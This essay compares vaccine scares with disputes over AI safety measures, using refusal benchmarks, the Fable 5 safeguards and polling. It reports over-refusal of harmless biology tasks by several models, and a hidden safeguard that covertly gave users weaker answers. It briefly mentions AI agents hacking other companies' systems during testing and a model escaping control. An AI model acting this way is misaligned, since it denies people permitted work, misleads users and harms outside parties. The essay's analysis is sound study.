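In Japan, the health ministry added the HPV vaccine to its routine programme in April 2013. In June, after similar reports of pain and other symptoms, the ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine while it investigated. Girls could still get the vaccine free if they asked, but uptake fell from about 70% to less than 1% and stayed there for years. A large survey of young women in the city of Nagoya found no increase in the reported symptoms among those who had been vaccinated, but the ministry did not resume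 its recommendation until April 2022. Simms, Hanley and colleagues (2020) estimated that the drop in vaccination from 2013 to 2019 would eventually lead to about 25,000 extra cases of cervical cancer and more than 5,000 deaths.

The suspension probably reduced uptake in two ways. It signaled to parents that the government was unsure, and it led local authorities to stop sending the invitations that prompted families to book an appointment. Alarming news reports had begun before June 2013, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. But news reports in Denmark were alarming too, and uptake there fell less and recovered within a few years. Denmark and Japan differ in many other respects, so the comparison is evidence, but not proof, that the suspension made the fall deeper and longer.

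A suspension in Samoa had faster consequences. Kaufman and colleagues describe how two children died after health workers accidentally mixed a muscle relaxant into their measles vaccine. The vaccine itself had not caused the deaths, but the government suspended the whole measles vaccination programme for a time. The suspension kept children from getting the vaccine and damaged parents' confidence in it. Eighty-three people, mostly small children, died in the measles outbreak that followed.

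### The CDC changes its wording

In November 2025, the U.S. CDC cast official doubt on its long-standing advice to parents that vaccines do not cause autism. It rewrote its web page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out the possibility, Good Morning America reported. Every such study leaves a small uncertainty, and the new wording relied on it. The Department of Health and Human Services, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has often claimed that vaccines cause autism, said the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

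Medical and autism organisations objected in AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) that more than 25 years of research had found no link. According to Funk's *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (2026), the CDC changed the page again in July 2026, while the Senate was considering a new director for the agency, but kept the sentence about the evidence.

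In August 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order calling for changes to the childhood vaccine recommendations. He publicly blamed the vaccines for a rise in autism, but *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had not produced evidence for this. The order called for splitting MMR into three vaccines given at different visits, which Wakefield had also proposed in 1998 without evidence. In October, KFF (2026) found that about half of American parents wrongly thought it was healthier to space vaccines out.

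There is little sign so far that the CDC's new wording has changed people's minds about vaccines and autism. KFF surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026, six months after the change, and found that belief that MMR has been proven to cause autism had not changed notably since KFF began asking in June 2023. Two-thirds had heard the claim, and 36% of parents thought it definitely or probably true. Most people were unsure either way.

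People may instead have become less willing to listen to the agency. KFF (2026) reported that trust in the CDC was at its lowest since the pandemic in February 2026, after the government cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children. Later in the year, 56% of adults had little or no confidence in the federal health agencies' advice on when children should have vaccines, according to KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026). Someone who no longer trusts the agency might ignore its doubts about autism, but also its advice to vaccinate.

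The effect on coverage will take longer to appear, because most children who were due for their first dose after November 2025 had not turned two a year later and will not start kindergarten until about 2030. The American government has not done what Japan's did. Kennedy and the CDC's new director, Erica Schwartz, still recommend MMR as the best protection against measles, and states still require it for school. In 2026 the government is therefore telling parents both that the vaccine is worth having and that childhood vaccines might cause autism.

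### Measles in 2026 and its other causes

On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the measles elimination status that the United States had held since 2000. Elimination means that measles has not spread continuously in a country for at least 12 months. A PAHO commission had found that measles was again spreading continuously in the United States, Mexico and Bolivia, according to Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026). The CDC had counted 5,412 cases that year, compared with fewer than 300 in all of 2024, and states had reported ten deaths, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). MMR coverage among children starting kindergarten had dropped from 95% in 2019–20 to 92% in 2025–26.

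The autism claim that started the scare in 1998 is only one of the causes, as Minnesota's outbreak shows. Zurek (2026) reports in *Minnesota measles cases hit 36-year high as U.S. loses elimination status* that the state had 203 cases by 19 November, the most since 1990, and that 177 of them were in rural Todd County, in the middle of the state. The county had had 57 cases three weeks earlier.

Only 61% of Todd County children born in 2023 had received a dose of MMR, compared with 81% across the state. One couple there told MPR News (*In Todd County, vaccine skepticism fuels measles surge*, 2026) that they had stopped vaccinating after their second child came out in hives following his injections and no one could explain it. They also said the pandemic had convinced them that officials could not be trusted. The county's health manager, Katherine Mackedanz, also blamed distrust since COVID-19,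 and added that most younger adults had never seen measles. None of them mentioned autism. A few interviews cannot show how common each reason was, but this distrust does not depend on Wakefield's claim.

The pandemic also kept children away from clinics. In MPR News' *Minnesota measles cases spike as outbreak in Todd County grows* (2026), state epidemiologist Jayne Griffith blames both these missed visits and false claims by federal officials. Worldwide, first-dose measles coverage fell from 86% before the pandemic to 81% in 2021. Clinics in many of the countries where it fell had moved staff to COVID-19 vaccination.

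Party politics now also influences vaccination. In *Partisan differences in childhood measles vaccination and general refusals*, Morton, Ouyang and colleagues matched the medical records of 46,924 American children with the voter registrations of adults in their households. Republican parents began to refuse vaccines more often than Democratic parents for children born from about 2000 onwards, and the gap reached 9.2 percentage points for those born in 2021. The difference in MMR coverage also widened, by about half a percentage point a year. Doctors don't record every refusal, and the families whose records could be matched were not typical of the country, so the size of the gap is less certain than its growth.

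In April 2025, 35% of Republicans thought the autism claim definitely or probably true, compared with 10% of Democrats, according to Healthbeat's *Measles misinformation is on the rise* (2025). Some Republican parents may have refused MMR because they believed the claim, and others may have come to believe it because people they agreed with on other matters did. It is also unclear from KFF's 2026 poll whether belief came before refusal. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a vaccine, 57% leaned towards believing that MMR causes autism, compared with 30% of those who had kept up to date. Belief may lead to refusal, but parents who refused for another reason may also find the claim a convenient justification. The other 43% did not lean towards believing the claim, so it is unlikely to have been their reason for skipping or delaying.

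The autism claim matters far more among Somali families in Minnesota. MMR coverage among their two-year-olds fell by 68 points, from 92% for children born in 2004 to about 24% in early 2026. Coverage among other children in the state started at 88%, and 81% of all Minnesotan children born in 2023 had the vaccine. Statewide causes such as the pandemic and politics therefore probably account for about seven points of the Somali decline, leaving about 60 that need an explanation specific to the community.

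Poor access to health care explains at most some of these 60 points. Researchers at the University of Minnesota studied more than 310,000 children born in the state from 2017 to 2021. Children were less likely to have MMR on time if their parents had little education, relied on public insurance or had received inadequate care in pregnancy. According to McDill (2025), in *New study finds significant disparities by ethnicity and race in measles vaccination*, about a third of Somali children had it by age two, compared with 85% of white children, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for social and economic circumstances. The researchers took this as a sign of cultural and informational barriers. Their records do not include parents' reasons, but the surveys of Somali parents point to concern about autism.

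Fear of immigration enforcement came too late to explain much of the fall in vaccination. Federal agents began a crackdown in Minneapolis in the winter of 2025–26, and many Somali residents became afraid to leave home, even to see a doctor. Maalimisaq's clinic moved its discussion group for Somali mothers online, and an imam, Yusuf Abdulle, said that nobody was thinking about childhood vaccination any more. But most children who were two that winter had been due for their first dose before the crackdown began. The crackdown is more likely to affect children who turned one during it. It also interrupted the mobile clinics and personal contact that local health workers had been relying on to bring coverage back up.

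## What would count as an unfounded claim about an AI safety measure?

The claim that MMR causes autism was simple, and researchers eventually tested it on more than a million children. Complaints about AI safety measures are more varied and harder to test, and some are true. Anyone asking whether unfounded claims could undermine these measures first needs a way to tell such claims from fair criticism.

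### Three kinds of measure and the usual charges

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, offers its most capable model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. People usually object that such safeguards make the model less useful, or that they let a company censor its users and impose its own politics.

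Testing a model before release is a company procedure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, reports many tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and hired outside evaluators for some. Critics often say that such testing achieves nothing, because the company evaluates its own model and then releases it anyway.

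California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Critics usually say that incident-reporting laws punish developers and burden them with too much paperwork.

### Four classes of claim

These charges can be sorted into four classes. The examples below are invented, and all concern the biology safeguard on Claude Fable 5 as it was when Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

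| Class | What puts a claim there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | A record or measurement contradicts it | "It blocks every science and maths question." |
| Claim without evidence | It concerns the past or present, and nobody has evidence able to support it | "It has delayed a new cancer drug." |
| Disputed prediction | It concerns the future, and informed people disagree | "It will slow medicine more than it reduces the danger." |
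| Well-founded criticism | Good evidence supports it | "It blocks ordinary school biology." |

The first evidence for the last example came from a small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The safeguard blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and an older Claude model answered all 120. An anonymous test of this size is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

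A claim about an AI safety measure is unfounded if it is false or lacks evidence. A disputed prediction is unfounded only if the speaker presents it as certain or as something that has already happened.

Many arguments about AI concern predictions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Guests who disagreed about human extinction or job losses mostly differed over causes and forecasts, and seldom over current facts. In the debate about AI companions, values and definitions mattered more. Guests on one long technical podcast may be more careful with facts than politicians or lobbyists, and the study was about the risks of AI rather than safety measures. Still, it suggests that checking facts would settle only some of these disputes.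 About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise, so a claim often has to be spelled out before anyone can judge it.

### A test for placing a claim

Four questions are usually enough to place a claim:

1. What exactly does it say? It should name the measure, the harm and what the measure is being compared with. A claim with several parts needs splitting up.
2. Is each part about the past or present, the future, the meaning of a word, or what matters most?
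3. If it is about the past or present, what evidence could support it, and does anyone have that evidence? For a harm caused by a safeguard, this usually means comparing the same model with and without it.
4. If it is a prediction, does the speaker present it as one and give reasons for it?

The answers depend on what people knew at the time, so a claim can move from one class to another, as the MMR claim did in 2002. The speaker's motives don't affect the answers, since a competitor with money at stake may still be right.

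The charge of "secret sabotage" against Fable 5 shows how the test works. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model had another safeguard, described in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. When the model detected a request for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, called this "secret sabotage". By the day after the release, Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

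Anthropic's own document confirmed that the model hid what it was doing from users, so this part of the charge was well-founded. "Secret" accurately describes what users saw, although the company had published the policy. Whether to call the behavior "sabotage" is a matter of word choice.

Other parts of the criticism were weaker. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, wrote sarcastically that the model would become "a bit dumb" when someone used AI to study Alzheimer's disease. The hidden safeguard targeted frontier language model development. It may also have caught medical work by mistake, but the post gave no evidence of this, so the claim was unfounded if taken literally. Neyshabur also argued that concentrating these abilities in one company slows scientific progress, which is a disputed prediction.

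Ball added that the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic said its reason was that it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Holding back competitors would serve either motive, so we cannot tell from the policy alone which one Anthropic had.

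Anthropic also estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Outsiders could not check this figure, and 0.03% of traffic could still include a large share of AI researchers' requests.

### How often safeguards block harmless requests

A good test of over-refusal compares harmless requests with dangerous ones that are otherwise alike. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous germ, and one about a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled germs. The researchers gave all 141 prompts to 19 models five times each and used other AI models to classify the answers. Even the third version describes legitimate research, so refusing it is not always right. The researchers therefore added 15 prompts that openly ask for something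 harmful.

| Model | Harmless protein, refused (%) | Toxin or most controlled germ, refused (%) | Openly harmful, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

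Biologists who complained about refusals in the spring of 2026 therefore had good evidence for their complaints about several leading models. Many of the refusals of harmless requests seem avoidable, since Grok refused every openly harmful request and almost none of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless tasks more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 already refused all the tasks about toxins and the most controlled germs.

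The benchmark may miss some of the benefit of a stricter safeguard. Anthropic defends a wide safety margin by arguing that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, but the benchmark's prompts named their targets openly. Weidener and colleagues also work for a company that uses such models for biology, so they would benefit from fewer refusals. They have published their code and all but the 15 openly harmful prompts, so others can check the results.

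It is less clear whether safer models generally refuse more. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These rates had almost no correlation with how often the models helped with harmful requests (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.8% of harmless prompts and helping with 0.16% of harmful requests. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. An earlier study of 32 models, cited by Weidener and colleagues, found that safer models tended to over-refuse.

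The charge of censorship also has some basis. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a small model, Llama-3-8B, refusing to help with a website for debate about controversial subjects and refusing to reply to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people. These refusals look like clumsy reactions to certain words rather than support for a political party. Deliberate political restriction is more plausible in Chinese models. A study cited by Weidener and colleagues found that they refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models do. A claim of political censorship therefore needs evidence about the particular model.

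All these rates come from prompts chosen to be difficult. A model that refuses 20% of them may refuse a far smaller share of ordinary users' requests.

### Whether safety training weakens reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They did this separately with two datasets, one with short, fixed reasoning followed by a flat refusal and the other with long reasoning before the answer. They then measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how accurately it answered three sets of mathematics and science questions.

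| Version | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Trained with long reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Trained with flat refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on flat refusals made the model much safer but reduced its accuracy by about half. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this way of training.

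A few months later, Xue and Mirzasoleiman largely avoided it by changing less of the model. Ordinary training can alter every number in a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), they left W fixed and added a small correction,

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the size of the correction. With r = 1, training adjusts only d + k numbers instead of d × k. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, that is 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Their idea was that learning to refuse is a simple change, so restricting the training to a simple change should leave the rest of the model's abilities mostly intact.

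In three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method made the models about as safe as full training did and kept reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses on some tests. The researchers did not test whether the models could resist deliberate attempts to trick them. The method did not work well on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason.

Preserving a model's reasoning does not prevent over-refusal. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the part of each safety adjustment that would have lowered reasoning performance. A 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 64.8% on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, down from 65.5%. But it refused 48% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 5%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this refusal rate to 22%.

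*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that one must reduce the other. Safety training can therefore damage a model, but the evidence does not support the claim that it always does. Most of these experiments used small open models and academic training methods. They do not show how safety training affects the usefulness of the leading commercial models, because outsiders can rarely test those models without it.

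### How the evidence compares with the evidence on MMR

Doctors have used MMR for decades, and the Danish cohort studies counted diagnoses of autism. Most studies of AI safeguards count answers to written prompts, which are a much less direct measure of harm.

Safeguards also change faster than researchers can study them. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. In August it retrained Fable 5's biology safeguard, and it says this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests, so the June result for school biology was probably out of date within two months.

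The benefits of a safeguard are harder to measure than its drawbacks. A student whose biology question is blocked will notice, but a prevented attack may leave no trace. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack could mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody had planned one. Even in tests, Al Hasan and Biswas found that two AI judges gave very similar results for over-refusal but differed substantially on which answers were harmful.

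The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that the tests companies run before releasing a model do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Legal duties have an even shorter track record, since California's reporting rule is less than a year old.

Because of this, some claims about AI safety measures may remain claims without evidence for years. Nobody has evidence comparable to the Danish studies to refute the claim that incident reporting slows useful research, or the claim that it achieves nothing.

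Supporters of these measures have the same problem. Anthropic's tests found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. This is a reason to have a safeguard, because the possible harm is so large, but it does not show how much harm the safeguard prevents.

### Overstated safety and mislabelled criticism

Supporters can make unfounded claims too. Some of the people most worried about AI complain of "safetywashing", which means presenting something as progress on safety when it does little to reduce harm. They argue that filters on offensive content mostly protect companies from embarrassment, and that calling them "safety" leads the public to dismiss warnings about much greater dangers. This is plausible, but their evidence for the effect on the public is mostly anecdotal.

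Refusal rates are easy to misuse because a high rate can look like a sign of safety. Airavata, an Indian model in Al Hasan and Biswas's study, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of dangerous ones. Researchers can also overstate their results. In their abstract, Sun and colleagues promise less over-refusal "without compromising general reasoning capabilities". But in their main results for the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning scores come from the version that refused 48% of harmless requests, not the one that refused 22%.

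Developers can report safety results more carefully. In its System Card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents. It also called one test of political manipulation inconclusive, partly because the people being influenced were simulated. Anthropic still has an interest in how its products look, but critics can check these specific statements.

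A warning about a valuable measure can be correct, as Britain's withdrawal of two MMR brands in 1992 shows. Officials and companies may still be tempted to call any damaging complaint misinformation. That would have been wrong about both main complaints against Fable 5 in June 2026. The model did block school biology, and one of its safeguards was hidden. Anthropic changed both after users objected. Dismissing those users would have delayed the repairs and made later denials, even accurate ones, less believable.

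The label also does not fit disputed predictions, because no existing fact can show that they are false. Answering each part of a complaint separately is more accurate. A company could admit that its safeguard blocked school biology, say that nobody has shown it delayed a drug, and explain why it expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks.

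## Who decides whether AI safety measures are used, and what would sway them?

Tens of thousands of families had to turn down the MMR vaccine each year for coverage in England to fall by twelve points, but a handful of people can be enough to change an AI safety measure. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls over their models, an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some were already doing parts of this.

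Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, and Congress has not agreed on a law (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House has also drafted a voluntary scheme for vetting new models before release, but in August it planned to share the details only with selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Outsiders therefore have no way to check claims that the vetting is useless or too strict.

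Frontier developers therefore make most of the decisions. Legislators can impose duties on them, as California's have, and large customers can ask for changes. Ordinary users choose among finished products. A parent could refuse MMR and accept every other vaccine, but a Claude user who dislikes its biology safeguard cannot switch it off. Models with public weights are an exception, because people with the right skills can retrain them to stop refusing requests. The closest parallel among the vaccine scares is Japan's suspension of its HPV vaccine recommendation, which one ministry decided for the whole country.

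### How a false claim could reach each group

Suppose someone falsely claims that a model's biology safeguard also makes it worse at mathematics. The developer would probably hear this from users' posts, customers' complaints or a rival's salespeople. It could check by running the same mathematics questions with the safeguard on and off. Parents could do far less to check the claim about MMR. But the developer would also have a motive to accept the false claim. Dropping the safeguard would save money and please customers, while strangers would suffer most of the harm if someone then misused the model.

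A developer would bear some of the consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Duball reports that OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over it. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Commercial pressure can also weaken a measure without any false claim. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack, and that its executives had asked for faster testing. But safety concerns sometimes outweigh commercial pressure. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the release of a new model because of them.

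Developers can also react within a day, as Anthropic did to the complaint about Fable 5's hidden safeguard. That complaint was accurate, but a false one could put a company under the same pressure before it had finished checking the claim.

Legislators cannot test a model themselves, and the witnesses who know most about it often work for the companies that a law would bind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how an argument based on fear of China reached them. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War", with a link to a letter containing a five-point plan. The investor Marc Andreessen had earlier used the same fear in an essay against AI safety regulation.

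The argument then reached Congress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties on the need to beat China, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The paper concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulating AI. Most of these claims are disputed predictions, but a false statement about what a bill requires could spread the same way, from a company's letter to a hearing, and then influence a vote. A legislator who believed the statement and opposed the bill would please the companies and avoid blame for losing a race. The legislator would lose some voters' support and perhaps contribute to a disaster years later, but few people would trace the disaster back to the vote.

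A large buyer, such as a hospital group, might hear the claim from its own staff or a competing supplier. It can run a trial before signing a contract, which would probably disprove the claim about mathematics. A claim that the safeguard protects nobody would be harder to test, and the buyer would have less reason to try, since an attack made with the model would probably harm someone else. Unlike most buyers, a government can also put political pressure on its supplier.

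Users would mostly hear the claim from other users. They can see a refusal for themselves but not a hidden loss of quality, and they can easily switch to another product.

Parents who believed the MMR claim had a strong reason to want the truth, because their own child risked measles without the vaccine and, they thought, autism with it. Someone deciding whether to use an AI safeguard often gains from removing it and bears only a small part of the risk. A false claim about the safeguard may therefore succeed even if it is less convincing than the MMR claim was, and a decision-maker can also use it as an excuse without believing it.

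### What the public wants

Public opinion affects these decisions mostly through elections and what people buy. Four American surveys measure support for safety rules. One is a 2025 Gallup poll, which Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The other three are from 2026: AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*.

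| Survey | People asked | What the question offered | For rules (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible | 80 | 9 |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78 | 8 |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The same standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66 | 21 (for a ban) |
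| Verasight | 1,690 adults, July 2026 | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89 | – |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86 | 9 |

Support for more AI regulation has also been growing. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among Republicans, 61% wanted more.

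The exact level of support depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, tried eight wordings about federal oversight and found support ranging from 59% to 78%, with the lowest figure for national-security testing of the most capable models. Respondents also give nothing up by saying yes to "safety standards", and Navigator Research found that people care more about inflation and the economy.

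Few of these people know much about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in summer 2026. Respondents judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right, about what they would score by guessing if everyone had to choose an answer. Daily users got 49% right, though 82% of them said they understood the basics. Many people would therefore be unable to spot a false statement about a particular safeguard.

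Their distrust of the industry could help or harm safety measures. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so an executive who called a safety law harmful might not convince many of them. But 43% of the people Verasight surveyed thought that rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit companies, and only 9% thought they were designed mainly to benefit the public. Many people would therefore be ready to believe a claim that a safeguard was really a company's way of controlling its users or shutting out competitors.

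Large majorities have not led to a federal law either. The Quinnipiac results came out the day after the White House accord, in which the government chose voluntary steps. Someone who wanted to stop a federal rule in 2026 did not need to change public opinion.

### What lowers support

The clearest measured drop in support for limits on AI followed an argument about China. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people twice how fast the United States should develop AI. At first, 19% wanted policies that let Americans develop it as quickly as possible. After considering the threat of China taking the lead, 33% did, while half still wanted limits. The poll had no comparison group, so some of the 14-point rise may have come from people guessing which answer the pollsters expected.

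Majorities still favored regulation in other surveys that included the China argument in the question. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The China argument is probably more persuasive to Republicans, because 54% of them and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

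In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The poll had no question about which mattered more, and people can hold both views without having decided between them.

The argument that regulation would harm innovation seems to persuade people only partly. In a 2025 University of Maryland survey, respondents were receptive to it, but majorities still backed all five regulations they were asked about.

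*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans. Those who read that AI was good for the environment became more optimistic about it and less supportive of regulation. The message did not mention any safety measure, so making AI sound useful can weaken support for rules even when nobody criticizes them.

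Messages do not always work, however. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment on the arms race between the United States and China. Most messages hardly changed people's preferences, but one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in an experiment across seven countries that people who knew more about AI, or thought it riskier, were more in favour of regulating it, so they might be more likely to resist such arguments. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. Educated parents were the first to turn against the MMR vaccine, so knowledge may have the opposite effect with AI, although knowing about AI is different from having more schooling.

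No published experiment appears to have tested whether a false claim about an AI safety measure reduces support for it. The studies above used arguments about China, cost or benefits, many of which are reasonable. They suggest that such arguments can move opinion by several points but usually leave a majority in favor of regulation. A vivid false claim about one safeguard might reduce support for it much more, or not at all.

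### When one developer matters more than many

A vaccination programme fails gradually as coverage falls below the herd immunity threshold, and no single family's refusal makes much difference. The effect of one AI developer refusing to use a safety measure depends on the kind of harm the measure is meant to prevent.

Some harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, affect only the person using the product. A developer that prevents them protects its own users, whatever other developers do. Similarly, the tetanus vaccine protects only the person who receives it, because tetanus does not spread from person to person. If a developer with a tenth of all users drops a safety measure of this kind, roughly a tenth of users lose the protection.

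Accidents that reach outsiders add up across developers. In August 2026 Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, after Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The victims in such cases have no say in the developer's precautions. If developer i has a probability qᵢ of causing a serious accident in a year, and accidents are independent, the chance of at least one among n developers is

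P = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

For example, ten developers might each have a 1% chance without a safety measure and a 0.1% chance with it. If none uses the measure, P is 9.6%. If five do, it is 5.4%, and if all ten do, it is 1.0%. The risk falls steadily, with no threshold beyond which the remaining developers become harmless. When nine use the measure, P is 1.9%, and the tenth developer accounts for about half of it.

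Some developers are more dangerous than others, though. If the one without the measure has a much more powerful model and a 10% chance of an accident, P is 10.8%, even though the other nine use the measure. That is higher than P would be if ten ordinary developers all went without it. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a model that escapes human control, where a single failure could be irreversible.

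Deliberate misuse is different again, because an attacker can choose the model. In the protein-design tests described earlier, several leading models refused every openly harmful request, while Mistral Large 3 refused almost none. If one model refuses, an attacker can try another, so protection depends on the least protected model that can do the job. A safeguard on the most capable model still helps as long as no unprotected model can do the same work, and it may stop careless attackers even after that. But if a false claim led one developer to drop the safeguard on a leading model, attackers everywhere could use that model, which is a wider effect than any one family could have had by refusing MMR.

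### Baum's warnings in 2018

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute considered false claims about superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than humans. He ranked the audiences roughly by importance, putting the groups that might build such a system first and the public last. One of his examples was the psychologist Steven Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AI with general abilities. A survey had counted 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's university.

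Baum expected corporate misinformation to be a particular danger. The tobacco industry had spent decades casting doubt on the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation, and fossil fuel companies had copied it. He argued in that paper and in a companion paper on politicised scepticism that AI companies might do the same once enough profit was at stake, though in 2018 he saw only hints of it.

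Baum mainly advised stopping false claims before they spread, because people often keep using information after learning that it is wrong. He suggested briefing prominent people, damaging the reputations of those who mislead, and encouraging employees to object, as Google's staff had over a military AI project. In one study he cited, which is especially relevant to laws, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen American state legislators, warning them that fact-checkers could harm their reputations. Those legislators then made fewer false statements. Baum had less hope for the courts, since the American case against the tobacco companies took ten years.

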